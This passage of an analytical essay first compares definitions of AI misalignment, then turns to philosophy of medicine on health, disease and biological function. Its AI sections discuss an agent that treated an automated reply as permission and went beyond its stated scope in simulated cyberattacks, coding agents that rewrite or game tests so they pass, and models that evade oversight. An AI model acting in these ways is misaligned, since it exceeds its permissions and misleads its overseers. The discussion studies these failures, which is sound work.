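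Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ordinary social norms and on versions they had rewritten to break them. In all three, the rewritten norms shifted the models' explanations for their choices from safety towards self-interest. However, their "misalignment rate" counts choices of a "norm-enforcing but potentially harmful action". That sounds more like revealing a friend's secret than concealing information to protect a reputation, so the measure does not seem to match the definition.

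These disagreements affect what developers ought to do. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment. The first is reliability at tasks, where an output is misaligned to the extent that it falls short of the most competent one. This is close to the gap view. The second is avoiding harmful social trends. The third is avoiding AI takeover, where a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world.

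A change can serve one of these ideals but work against another. Reducing a model's tendency to invent facts makes it more reliable, so by the first ideal it becomes more aligned. But someone worried about takeover may object, because a model that understands its situation better could evade oversight more effectively if it had the wrong goals. Jha and colleagues describe this as a conflict between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence. The objection is a good reason to study a model's goals alongside its accuracy, but it doesn't justify leaving the errors in, since they cause harm now and the bad goals may not exist.

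### A test case from the cybersecurity simulations

These definitions lead to different conclusions about the AI Security Institute's September 2026 simulations, particularly the runs in which GPT-6 Astra took a reply as permission even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Inability does not explain the runs in which the model went on to complete a harmful action that nobody had requested. Misunderstanding might explain them, since a person can suspect that a reply is automatic and still believe that whoever set it up meant it as permission. But it explains less well the runs in which the instructions had stated the scope explicitly.

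Going ahead despite a doubt in the model's own reasoning looks like misalignment by Shah and colleagues' standard, because the relevant fact was available to the system. Chen and colleagues would probably agree if they accepted that the task was harmless and that the model was working reliably without the filters the institute had switched off. Nguyen and colleagues' definition fits less well. The targets were simulated, so nobody was hurt, and Help Net Security does not report a self-interested justification.

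Whether Carlsmith's definition covers Astra depends on what Astra's objective was. The CoinRun agent ran somewhere its designers had not wanted it to go, but an agent that leaves its permitted scope to finish an assigned task may be pursuing the right end by forbidden means. Langosco and colleagues mention pursuit of the correct objective by undesirable means as a separate concern from goal misgeneralisation. A defender of the distinct-kind view can answer that the intended objective was to finish the task within the scope, and that the agent pursued a different objective without that limit. That answer is reasonable when the limit was explicit. But if every unstated preference also counts as part of the objective, almost any clumsy action becomes the pursuit of a different goal.

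A doubt written in a language model's reasoning does not prove that the model acted in spite of it, because the stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the action. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that auditors can still hold a system to the explanation it gives, much as an official must answer for the reasons she states. That may be enough to assign responsibility, but not to support the distinct-kind view, which is about what the system was actually pursuing.

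### Inability and another goal can look the same

Critics of the view can point out that nobody observes a goal directly. Langosco and colleagues say that a CoinRun agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. If so, one could say that the agent's goal is the coin but its perception is poor. They found that a few randomised levels greatly improve the agent, but those levels could have taught it either what to pursue or what a coin looks like away from the wall.

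They offer a formal test to tell the two apart. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a system took. On one, the system was an agent pursuing some reward function *R*. On the other, it was a device, which here means a policy *d* that follows fixed probabilities without optimising anything. The test calculates how probable each explanation makes the path, averaged over all the goals or devices under consideration:

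*p*_agt(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η is the weight that each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new situation but its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid of squares, where the possible goals were simply the squares that the agent could reach. They generated four types of path and calculated the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

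| Type of path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training situation | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old goal after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly classified the policy heading for the wrong square as goal-directed and the policy that had memorised a route as not goal-directed. So the distinction can be made precise, and sometimes it can be drawn from behaviour alone. But the researchers had constructed clear examples and knew every possible goal. They concede that it is generally hard to say in advance which goals a system might have, and no one could list the possible goals of a coding agent. They also concede that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger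 environments.

A more practical method is to change the situation so that the two explanations predict different behaviour, as the permeable wall did for two possible goals. The programmer could make her test files read-only. If the agent then fixes the bug, it already had the ability, so inability does not explain why it rewrote the tests. If it still fails, she has learned less, since it may have rewritten the tests because it couldn't find the bug.

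In some failures, an agent pursues the wrong goal and does so incompetently. In the game Keys and Chests, the screen displayed the keys that the agent had already collected, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to collect them again.

A related difficulty is that the two kinds of failure may share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that generate possible targets and then decide which to pursue. These agents can fail by misjudging which targets they can reach. Correcting these misjudgements reduces capability failures, because evaluating targets is one of the abilities an agent needs, and it also reduces goal misgeneralisation, because the agent then chooses fewer bad targets. The paper calls the distinction between the two failures a "sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint", but does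 not base its method on it.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation is a natural category, partly because it has distinct causes. The planning agents are a counterexample to any claim that goal misgeneralisation always has distinct causes. Supporters of the distinct-kind view can still base the distinction on what a system does with its abilities, whichever component is at fault. But they then lose one of their practical arguments, because a failure that differs in this way does not always need a different repair.

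### Whether "trying" adds anything

Another objection is that talk of goals only redescribes behaviour. Saying that an agent is trying to make the tests pass may just be a short way of saying that it edits whatever makes them pass. Carlsmith notes that it is tempting to say even a thermostat is trying to keep a house at a certain temperature, so he prefers to speak of planning. Nguyen and colleagues go further by treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose explanations auditors can examine, and they say explicitly that this is a method, not a claim that the system is a moral agent.

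Carlsmith replies that attributing a goal is justified if it helps to predict behaviour. People can predict that a woman who wants to travel to New York will buy a ticket, check when the flight leaves and get up early to pack, without knowing how her brain produces these actions. He counts a system as planning in pursuit of objectives if it does something close enough to this for similar predictions to work. He sees no need to distinguish a system that really has objectives from one that only behaves as if it did, provided the difference doesn't affect the predictions.

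On this account, a claim that a system has a goal can be false. In the grid experiment, for example, the agent explanation did worse than the device explanation for the policy that had memorised its route. But the goals the account identifies may be very thin. "Runs to the right and avoids obstacles" predicts everything the CoinRun agent did at the permeable wall without mentioning a goal. The CoinRun experiment is good evidence that abilities can carry over to new situations when the intended behaviour does not. It is much weaker evidence that the agent wanted anything, and Langosco and colleagues say that their results do not show a network searching internally for ways to achieve an objective.

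The predictive reply is stronger for systems that adapt their methods. An agent blocked from editing the test file might change the program that runs the tests and, if blocked there too, make the code recognise the tests and return the expected answers. "Trying to make the tests pass" would predict this sequence better than a list of the agent's earlier edits. Such flexibility comes in degrees, and Carlsmith accepts that similarity to human planning does too. Defenders of the distinct-kind view can allow for unclear cases, but they then have to specify how much flexibility a system needs before its failure counts as misalignment.

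Carlsmith suggests that, if necessary, people could stop talking about alignment and discuss only unintended or catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. They would then need another way to explain why they expect a system to behave that way. He thinks they might be able to argue directly from how training generalises to new situations, without mentioning objectives, but he finds the case for expecting AI systems to seek power more convincing when it includes objectives.

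## Whether disease is a degree of the normal state or a state with its own norms

Before the nineteenth century, most European doctors thought disease differed in kind from health. In *The Normal and the Pathological* (1943, enlarged 1966), the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem describes two versions of this idea. In one, disease is a thing that enters the body and can leave it, as a parasitic worm does. In the other, which goes back to the Greek medicine of Hippocrates, disease is a disturbance of the whole body's balance and also the body's effort to find a new one.

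### Disease as too much or too little of something normal

In the early nineteenth century, the French doctor François Broussais proposed that every disease is too much or too little excitation of the tissues, compared with normal. The stimulants that keep a person healthy therefore make her ill when they act too strongly or too weakly. The philosopher Auguste Comte took up this principle in 1828. He held that a diseased state goes beyond the limits within which a healthy body varies but never produces anything really new.

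The principle was attractive partly because it let doctors learn about health from disease. Experiments on living bodies are difficult because changing one thing disturbs many others. Comte pointed out that illness alters the body more gradually, and that a recovery lets the researcher check her conclusions. The principle also seemed to make rational treatment possible, since a doctor who knows how a function normally works and how far it has deviated knows what to restore.

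Comte gave no medical examples, but the physiologist Claude Bernard supplied one in his lectures on diabetes in 1877. Bernard had shown that animals make sugar as well as getting it from plants, and that healthy blood always contains some. The kidneys pass sugar into the urine when its level in the blood exceeds a threshold. So a diabetic's blood contains more sugar than usual but nothing foreign. Bernard thought the patient's thirst, hunger and output of urine also differed from a healthy person's only in intensity. He concluded that nobody can perceive where the normal state becomes the diseased one.

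### Canguilhem's objections

Canguilhem accepts Bernard's measurements but denies that they explain what makes diabetes a disease. He borrows an example from the medical historian Henry Sigerist. The number of white blood cells rises both during digestion and at the start of an infection, so the same count can come from a healthy person or a sick one. A laboratory can measure the calcium in a blood sample, but the result is a sign of illness only because doctors have connected such results with patients who were ill.

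He then asks what Bernard means by the normal state. If it is just a set of quantities, a diabetic has a different quantity of sugar, and nothing in the chemistry makes one quantity worse than another. If it is a healthy state, which is good for the person in it, disease can't be an extension of it, because more of something good for her would not be an illness. Bernard shifts between these meanings in his definitions. He sometimes calls disease a quantitative variation, and sometimes a "disproportion" or "discordance", which are not amounts of anything.

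Canguilhem instead looks at the whole organism. A single symptom may be an ordinary function working harder than usual, while the organism behaves in a new way. In a later essay, also called *The Normal and the Pathological*, he describes diabetes as a disorder of nutrition, in which the body's use of sugar depends on many factors that the hormone system coordinates. The high sugar level is one result of a change in that whole arrangement.

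Canguilhem accepts that a person can pass between health and disease through every intermediate stage, but he thinks a gradual change can still lead to something different. He compares this with colour. Physicists describe colours by wavelength, which varies continuously, but people still see red and blue as different.

Canguilhem argues that the standard for what is normal comes from living things themselves rather than from chemistry. In his view, doctors aim at a certain state because the patient already regards it as normal, and the patient's judgement extends a preference that every living thing has for some outcomes over others. When waste products build up in an animal and poison it, each step obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, but the animal normally works against that outcome by getting rid of the waste. A falling stone, by contrast, does nothing to favour one outcome over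 another. Canguilhem therefore calls life "normative", meaning that living things establish norms as well as conform to them.

Canguilhem denies that he gives biological norms any human content, although his view can sound like attributing human values to bacteria. He asks how people could have come to make value judgements if nothing like them already existed in simpler life. That argument is not decisive, because evolution has produced many abilities that simpler organisms lacked even in rudimentary form. Later philosophers have tried to find a firmer basis for such norms in theories of biological function.

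### What Canguilhem took from Goldstein's patients

Canguilhem's account of life with a disease draws most on Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist who treated soldiers with brain injuries from the First World War. A patient given a task he could no longer do might become anxious and disorganised in general, instead of just failing at it. Goldstein called this a catastrophic reaction. Patients could avoid it by keeping to a smaller, more predictable environment, where they managed fairly well.

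In the later essay, Canguilhem concludes that a sick person has norms, but inferior ones that work only in this "shrunken" environment. A healthy person can live by several norms and establish new ones when conditions change. Health even includes the ability to fall ill and recover, and each disease reduces a person's power to overcome other diseases.

A trained runner may have a resting pulse of 40 beats a minute, and so may a man whose heart's electrical signals are blocked. When they climb a flight of stairs, the runner's pulse rises to meet the demand, but the other man's may barely change, and he may feel faint. He can live in reasonable comfort as long as he avoids stairs.

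Goldstein also held that a doctor should judge a patient against her own state in other situations or at other times, not against a statistical average. Canguilhem agrees, and therefore separates an anomaly from an abnormality. An anomaly is only a difference, such as colour blindness or an unusual gene. It becomes pathological if the person's environment and way of life turn it into a handicap. Colour blindness hardly matters to a translator, but it can end a train driver's career. Domestic animals likewise live with anomalies that would soon kill them in the wild.

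Canguilhem uses evolution to argue that a departure from the typical form is not always a disease. New species begin with individuals that differ from the rest. If every such difference were a disease, then whenever one spread enough to become typical, disease would have produced the normal state, which he considers a contradiction. Someone who defines disease by what is typical at the time could accept this result, but would have to allow that a trait can stop being a disease merely because more individuals have it.

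Canguilhem argues that there is a boundary between health and disease even if the same trait can be harmless for one person and pathological for another. He thinks the boundary differs between people but is absolute for each of them. He writes that a man who begins to feel sick and behave as a sick man has "become a different man".

People can be ill without knowing it, which is a difficulty for that reply. The surgeon René Leriche, whom Canguilhem quotes, thought that a definition of disease had to leave out the patient's experience. Canguilhem answers with another of Leriche's remarks, that a lesion by itself is not yet a disease of the patient. Few doctors would say this of a small cancer found by chance. Canguilhem could more plausibly say that a patient with such a cancer has already lost some of her ability to withstand future demands. But a doctor could assess that ability without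 asking her how she feels, so this answer gives the patient's own judgement less authority than Canguilhem wants it to have.

### Boorse's statistical alternative

Since the 1970s, the American philosopher Christopher Boorse has defended a theory that needs neither the patient's judgement nor the doctor's values. In his biostatistical theory, disease is functioning below the level statistically typical of a reference class. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, sets out its parts:

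- An organism's overall goals are to survive and reproduce.
- The normal function of a part or process is its statistically typical contribution to those goals.
- A contribution is typical or not within a reference class, which consists of organisms of the same species, sex and age group. In 1977 Boorse also included race.
- An organism is healthy if all its parts function normally in this sense.

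The reference class is necessary because bodies differ so much. A testosterone level that is normal in a man would usually be a sign of disease in a woman.

Suppose a woman's heart does its work with efficiency *e*, and let *F*(*e*) be the share of her reference class whose hearts are less efficient. Her heart is then diseased if

*F*(*e*) < *q*,

where *q* is a small number such as 0.02. Boorse leaves the exact cut-off to convention. Doust, Walker and Rogers, in *Current dilemmas in defining the boundaries of disease*, think that he thereby leaves out something doctors need, and they illustrate this with chronic kidney disease, heart attacks and polycystic ovary syndrome. Boorse can reply that most useful concepts have vague edges. This is a fair defence of his definition, although it doesn't help a patient whose kidneys are close to the line.

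The theory does not treat everything rare as a disease. An unusually efficient heart may be as uncommon as an unusually weak one, but it is not diseased. The theory also avoids Bernard's problem of explaining why more sugar is worse. It counts high blood sugar as pathological if the body's regulation of sugar contributes less than it typically does to survival and reproduction.

The best argument for Boorse's theory is that it allows a whole society to be wrong about what is a disease. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness. If disease were simply whatever doctors and their society found undesirable, it would be hard to call his diagnosis wrong. Boorse can say that it was false, because no part of these people was functioning below its typical level. The theory also applies easily to plants, animals and people with undetected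 cancer.

Boorse separates the claim that something is a disease from the claim that it is bad or needs treatment. He needs this separation because his theory has some unwelcome results. Kingma notes that Boorse classes homosexuality as a disease, on the grounds that it interferes with typical reproductive function, but that he denies it is therefore bad or needs treatment.

### Who belongs in the reference class

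Kingma accepts that facts determine how a liver compares with others, but she objects that none determine which livers it should be compared with. If heavy drinkers had a reference class of their own, many of their damaged livers would be typical and therefore healthy. Boorse cannot allow this, but he also can't exclude the class on the grounds that heavy drinkers tend to have liver disease, because his theory is supposed to explain what disease is.

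Boorse describes a suitable reference class as "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". Kingma examines each part of this phrase. Commonness doesn't determine whether a class is natural, because short-sighted people are common but shouldn't form a reference class, while queen bees are rare but should. Uniformity doesn't rule out classes defined by disease, because people with the same genetic syndrome can resemble each other closely. "Design" might refer to what natural selection maintains, but selection also maintains the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse denies that evolutionary history is relevant to health.

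She then imagines a theory identical to Boorse's except that it groups people by sexual orientation as well as by age and sex. By this theory, gay men are healthy, because their functioning is typical of their class. The facts about bodies are the same under both theories, so whether homosexuality is a disease depends on which theory is correct. Boorse therefore assumes an answer that his theory was supposed to provide.

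Kingma expects Boorse to reply that the classes he uses are the ones that define health. Medicine could have focused on something else, but that wouldn't make health a matter of values, just as choosing to build in wood doesn't make "wood" an evaluative concept. She accepts the comparison but answers that when people argue about whether something is a disease, they are arguing about which concept to use, and Boorse can't settle that argument by pointing out that his concept is factual.

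In a later reply, Boorse also challenged her to show that doctors ever choose reference classes other than his. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (2022) answers that they do in defining adult osteoporosis. By the standard definition, an older woman has the disease if her bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. If doctors compared her with women her own age and kept the same cut-off, only about 0.6% of any age group would count as having the disease (assuming a bell curve), however fragile old people's bones became.

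Diagnosing weak bones in children raises the same problem. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) finds that doctors also take into account a child's stage of puberty, bone age, body size and muscle mass. Adjusting for puberty prevents a healthy late developer from being misdiagnosed, but adjusting for muscle mass might hide weak bones in a child with a muscle-wasting disease. Doctors have to use what they already know about health and disease to decide which adjustments to make, which is the circularity that Kingma described.

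Boorse's defenders have tried to state a rule for excluding the wrong classes. Kingma's *A note on being healthy* criticises a proposal by the philosopher Wiśniewski, which excludes a class if the feature that defines it causes its members' poorer survival. This rule excludes people with diabetes as a class but allows people with sugar in their urine, because the sugar is only a symptom. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) instead argues that the charge of circularity sets too high a standard for a theory, and that naturalists can resist the conclusion that personal or cultural values separate health from disease.

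That defence has some force. Many sciences start with clear cases and adjust their definitions to fit them, and the choice of age groups need not express anyone's moral opinions. But Boorse made a stronger claim, that facts alone distinguish health from disease. Kingma's examples show that they do so only after somebody has chosen a comparison group, though she grants that the theory is free of values once somebody has made that choice.

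### The dispute over high blood pressure

Whether a disease differs from health in degree or in kind can be partly a question of fact. In the 1950s and 1960s, two British doctors, Robert Platt and George Pickering, disagreed about essential hypertension, high blood pressure with no identifiable cause. Platt thought there were two populations, one whose blood pressure rose steeply in middle age, perhaps because of a single dominant gene, and one whose blood pressure rose very little. Pickering thought there was one population with a continuous range of pressures, which many genes influenced. He wrote that "we can make essential hypertension as common or as rare as we wish", depending on where doctors draw the line.

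If Platt was right, roughly half of a typical patient's siblings would have inherited the gene, so a graph of the siblings' blood pressures in middle age should have two peaks, whereas Pickering's view predicted one. The data did not settle the matter. Zanchetti, in an essay review of *Platt versus Pickering*, recalls that Platt's last paper covered only 350 siblings of 178 patients, and Pickering could easily object that extra peaks might appear by chance in so small a group. Pickering had far more data, but he had adjusted the readings for age and sex, and Platt found a different number of peaks when he redid the calculation. People who measure blood pressure also tend to favour certain final digits, which can distort the curve.

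Counting peaks is a poor test because two populations don't always produce two peaks. If two groups of equal size each have a bell-shaped distribution of the same width, their combined curve has a single peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

Both men later softened their claims. Platt said that inheritance through a single gene had never been more than a hypothesis. Pickering conceded that a small group of patients might have such a gene, but expected researchers to identify them by a specific biochemical fault rather than by a bump in the distribution of blood pressure.

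Most specialists resisted Pickering's view at first. Zanchetti attributes its later success to studies in the 1960s that found that the risk of heart disease rises steadily with blood pressure, and to trials in which lowering blood pressure helped patients, whatever method doctors used. The trials were weak evidence for one population rather than two, since lowering blood pressure could help just as much in either case.

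Genetic studies give more direct evidence. Pearce, in *The Pickering-Platt debate*, reports that researchers have found more than 500 places in the genome that each slightly affect blood pressure. He takes this as limited support for Platt, but Pickering predicted many small effects. *Harnessing the power of genomics in hypertension* likewise concludes that later studies supported the view that many genes are involved, though it also mentions rare disorders in which a single gene causes high blood pressure. Hypertension is therefore mostly a matter of degree, with a few distinct diseases among its causes.

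### Tests for hidden categories in psychiatry

Psychologists have developed better tests than counting peaks, known as taxometric methods. The American psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues designed them to detect a hidden category, or taxon, from the way several symptoms vary together. In one of these methods, a researcher takes three symptoms, sorts people by the first, and divides them into groups from low to high. Within each group she calculates the covariance of the other two symptoms, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. If there is a hidden category and the symptoms are otherwise unrelated, the covariance in each group is

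cov = *p*(1 − *p*) *d*₁*d*₂,

where *p* is the share of the group that belongs to the category, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the average differences in the two symptoms between people inside and outside it. The covariance is near zero in the groups at either end, which contain almost only one sort of person, and highest where the two sorts are evenly mixed. A graph of it therefore has a peak in the middle. If the symptoms depend on a single continuous trait, there should be no such peak.

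Researchers used to judge these graphs by eye. They now usually simulate two sets of data that resemble their own, one with a hidden category and one without, and see which simulated curve is closer to the real one. The comparison gives an index,

CCFI = *Fit*_dim / (*Fit*_dim + *Fit*_cat),

where *Fit*_dim is the distance of the real curve from the simulated curve for a continuous dimension, and *Fit*_cat its distance from the simulated curve for a category. Values above 0.55 favour a category and values below 0.45 a dimension.

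*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings based on this index. Five times as many findings supported a dimension as supported a category, and the average index was 0.40. Mental disorders averaged 0.42 and normal differences, such as personality traits, averaged 0.36, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Six conditions or traits remained plausible categories, including autism, alcohol use disorder and problem gambling.

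The results depended heavily on the method, with 57.8% of findings made without the index favouring a category, compared with 16.7% of those made with it. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the older categories were probably spurious. A newer study, *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, finds that the symptoms of internet gaming disorder also lie on a continuum.

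The evidence on autism has since weakened. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of developmental conditions. All five studies of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder as a whole supported a dimension, as did both studies of language impairment. Studies of autism mostly supported a category, but nearly all of this evidence came from samples that combined people recruited because of a diagnosis with people recruited in other ways.

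To see how much this mattered, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a trait that they had made continuous. They drew 1,000 people from the general population and added 1,000 people with a diagnosis, all from the top 1% of the trait. In 1,000 repetitions the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, so the test consistently detected a category that didn't exist. When they drew everyone from the general population, the median was 0.47, which is inconclusive. The simulation shows that combining patients with other people can create an apparent boundary, though it doesn't show that autism is continuous. Platt, who worked from hospital patients and their families, may have faced a similar risk.

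### Why a continuous curve does not refute Canguilhem

Even if blood pressure and most mental disorders are continuous, this does not prove Broussais and Bernard right against Canguilhem, because he did not claim that sick people form a separate cluster. He agreed that every intermediate stage exists. His objection was that Bernard wrongly inferred from the lack of a gap that health and disease differ only in amount.

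A graph of blood pressure records one measurement from each of many people, whereas Canguilhem was writing about how one person copes with changing conditions. The runner and the man with the blocked heart signals would appear at the same point on a graph of resting pulse. A sharp division also doesn't have to involve disease, since blood groups are separate categories and none of them is an illness.

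People who accept a continuous curve still need a way to decide who is ill. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* points out that if a trait is continuous, any cut-off has to come from criteria outside the diagnosis. Toffalini and colleagues suggest impairment, risk and the expected benefit of support. These criteria concern how well someone's life is going, which Canguilhem said was the source of the standard. Boorse would use survival and reproduction instead, and a continuous curve is compatible with either view.

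If no distribution could count against Canguilhem's claim that disease is a different way of living, the claim needs support from elsewhere. The obvious source is repeated observation of the same person under different demands. A sick person's body might settle into a new stable pattern that fails outside a narrow range, as he and Goldstein thought. Or it might do everything it did before, only less well, in which case saying that it has its own norms would add little to Bernard's account.

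The range of conditions a person can tolerate can be measured, and it too comes in degrees. Doctors can record how far a pulse rises on a treadmill, and patients will fall all along the scale. Canguilhem can accept this, since he describes health as "a certain latitude", which someone can have more or less of. But he can't accept that the treadmill result alone makes a patient ill, because a result that would end a mountain guide's career may make no difference to a retired clerk.

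## How biological functions make malfunction possible

A treadmill test measures how far a man's pulse rises, but to conclude that his heart is failing, a doctor also has to assume that it was supposed to do more. Philosophers of biology call what a part is supposed to do its function, and they disagree about which facts determine a part's function.

Unlike a thermostat, a heart seems able to fail regardless of what anyone wants. In *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, Barandiaran (2025) also contrasts the heart with a planet, which does nothing wrong when its orbit becomes unstable.

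A theory of function has to allow a part to operate and still do its job badly. If the function of a heart were whatever it does, a heart that quivered without moving blood would have the function of quivering and would perform it perfectly. If a heart had the function of pumping only while it pumped, the quivering heart would have no function to fail at. On either definition, no heart could malfunction, and the word "function" would add nothing to a description of what hearts do.

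Boorse bases the standard for malfunction on what is statistically typical. The main alternatives base it on a part's ancestry or on the needs of the body that the part belongs to.

### What natural selection favoured

Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Organisms have the trait today because that effect helped their ancestors to survive or reproduce. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the eye-blink reflex, which exists because it protected the eyes of ancestral animals. Blinking also briefly interrupts vision, but that is not its function, because interrupting vision did not help those animals.

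Millikan's version shows how a part can have a function it cannot perform. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) explains that Millikan assigns functions to members of families in which later members are copies of earlier ones. A badly deformed heart belongs to the family of hearts because of its descent, so its function is to pump even if it never does. *Biological normativity* (Veit, 2021) describes a strain of mouse that becomes obese because its receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, are faulty. The receptors malfunction because they cannot do what such receptors were selected to do.

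A function can also cover a situation that has never occurred. Suppose a bee finds nectar in a place no bee has visited. Its dance has the function of sending other bees there because selection favoured the mechanism that makes dances point to nectar, even though selection never favoured a dance that points to that place. Millikan extends the idea to behaviour animals learn.

Unlike Boorse's theory, the selected-effects account allows a failure to become common without becoming normal. If a parasite damaged the liver of almost every animal in a population, the livers would still be failing to do what livers were selected for. Griffiths and Matthewson (2018), in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, prefer this account to Boorse's as the basis for an objective theory of disease.

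New traits are harder for the theory to handle. If an animal is born with a mutation that lets it see better at night, the ability helps at once, but it has no history of selection, so by the definition it has no function. If the animal later lost the ability, nothing would have malfunctioned. Barandiaran raises this objection, along with a similar one about features that arise from the way bodies organise themselves as they grow. A defender can answer that a useful new trait gains a function only after selection has preserved it. This answer is consistent, but it means a physiologist cannot find out what a part is for just by studying how the animal works.

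Critics also object that a trait's history has no effect on how it works now. Suppose two animals are identical molecule for molecule, but one was born and the other formed by accident. Both hearts pump blood, and both animals will die if their hearts stop. On the selected-effects account only the first heart has a function, although the difference in history affects nothing that happens inside either animal. Defenders can reply that asking what hearts are for means asking why hearts exist, which history does explain, though this reply suits an evolutionary biologist's question better than a doctor's.

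Whether a trait is malfunctioning can also depend on how far back in its history of selection we look. Sterelny and Griffiths describe the human appendix as an adaptation that no longer helps anyone, because people no longer need the bacteria it housed to digest cellulose. Cofnas, like many supporters of the theory, counts only recent selection, so on this view an appendix without those bacteria is not malfunctioning. However, nobody has fixed exactly how recent the selection must be.

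### Dysfunction and harm

Jerome Wakefield built the selected-effects account into a definition of mental disorder. By this definition, which Veit thinks applies just as well to other diseases, a condition is a disorder only if it meets two requirements:

- Some mechanism fails to do what natural selection designed it to do.
- People judge the result harmful by the standards of their society.

If a disorder requires both dysfunction and harm, severe grief doesn't qualify if people evolved to grieve, because it is then harmful without being a dysfunction. A harmless fault doesn't qualify either. Wakefield (2014) defends the harm requirement against Boorse, who thinks a dysfunctional part is enough. Wakefield gives four medical examples in which he thinks a part is dysfunctional but the person has no disorder: healthy carriers of a disease, people who are HIV-positive, people with benign mutations,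 and people whose internal organs mirror the usual arrangement. The mirror-image example supports his point well. The HIV example is less convincing, because untreated infection usually does serious harm.

*A domino theory of disease* proposes that a dysfunction is a disease only if it makes many other parts of the body fail too, like the first domino in a row. This criterion would exclude trivial faults.

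Wakefield intends the first requirement to be a matter of biological fact and only the second to involve values. *Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis* objects that values can enter at the first as well, because one trait may have been both an advantage and a disadvantage to its bearers, and biologists can then describe its function in several ways that all fit the evidence. For example, the brain's reward system may be working well in an addict if we say that selection favoured it for repeating whatever proved rewarding, but it is failing if we say that selection favoured it for pursuing food and mates. If the evolutionary record favours neither description, Wakefield's first requirement does not settle whether the addict has a disorder. This problem affects only some cases, however, since no reasonable description of the leptin receptors makes the obese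 mice healthy.

### What the rest of the body depends on

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) explain functions by a living thing's present organisation. An organism must constantly take in matter and energy to rebuild its own parts, whereas a rock stays as it is until something breaks it. The heart, for example, keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body in turn maintains the heart.

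Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, define a function by three conditions. The trait must help maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to. That organisation must help produce and maintain the trait. The system must also have what they call organisational closure. This means that its parts control one another's conditions so that together they maintain the system, though none could do so alone. An enzyme, for example, controls the speed of a chemical reaction without being used up in it, and the cell that makes the enzyme needs that reaction to survive.

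Norms come from this mutual dependence. Barandiaran illustrates it with a minimal cell that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Substance A breaks down into B and waste W. B breaks down into C and M, the material of the cell's membrane. C combines with food F to make more A. The membrane decays, so B must produce M fast enough to replace what is lost. The membrane must let in food fast enough to keep the cycle running but slowly enough that the cell does not burst. Each part must work at a certain rate for the others to continue.

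On this account, the animal with better night vision can have a new function immediately, and the two identical animals' hearts have the same function. But not everything that helps an organism survive is a function. Barandiaran imagines a farmer who unconsciously gives more food to brown-eyed rabbits. Brown eyes help these rabbits survive, but nothing else in the rabbit's body depends on them, so they don't have a function.

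Reproductive organs are a difficulty for the account, because they often do nothing to keep the organism alive. A Pacific salmon uses its last strength to spawn and then dies. Saborido and colleagues respond by applying the account to organisations that extend over more than one generation.

A more basic objection is that a condition of existence isn't yet a norm. A flame goes out without oxygen, but it doesn't follow that it ought to have oxygen. Supporters can reply that an organism, unlike a flame, builds and repairs the parts that keep it going. This still doesn't show that the organism ought to survive, but a theory of malfunction may not need to show that. A tapeworm's hooks can work well or badly for the tapeworm even if nobody else wants it to survive.

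### The two-order definition

The organisational account at first made it hard to explain how a living animal could have a malfunctioning part. On that account, a part is functioning as long as it does enough to keep the animal alive, and otherwise the animal dies, so there would be "no wrong that is not immediate death", as Barandiaran puts it.

Saborido, Moreno and Mossio solved this by adding regulation. *Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) uses this word for control by specialised subsystems that take no part in producing the cell's basic components. In an animal, the nervous system can shift the whole body from one way of maintaining itself to another. When danger appears, for example, it speeds up the heart, widens the blood vessels in the muscles and slows digestion.

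Moreno and Mossio, quoted by Barandiaran, give the example of a coronary artery that cannot widen enough when the heart speeds up. Suppose the artery must carry 250 millilitres of blood a minute at rest and 1,000 during a sprint, but can carry at most 600. It meets the first-order norm, which is set by the needs of the resting body, but not the second-order norm, which applies when the nervous system signals the body to sprint. By their definition, a part malfunctions when it meets the first-order norm but fails the second-order norm, and so prevents the body from making the shift, in this case from rest to sprinting.

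In *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, Saborido and Moreno (2015) define malfunction for medicine partly by the body's attempts to compensate. In their account, a part malfunctions if it has a function, cannot perform it within the range the rest of the body needs, and triggers a regulatory response that does not fully make up for the failure.

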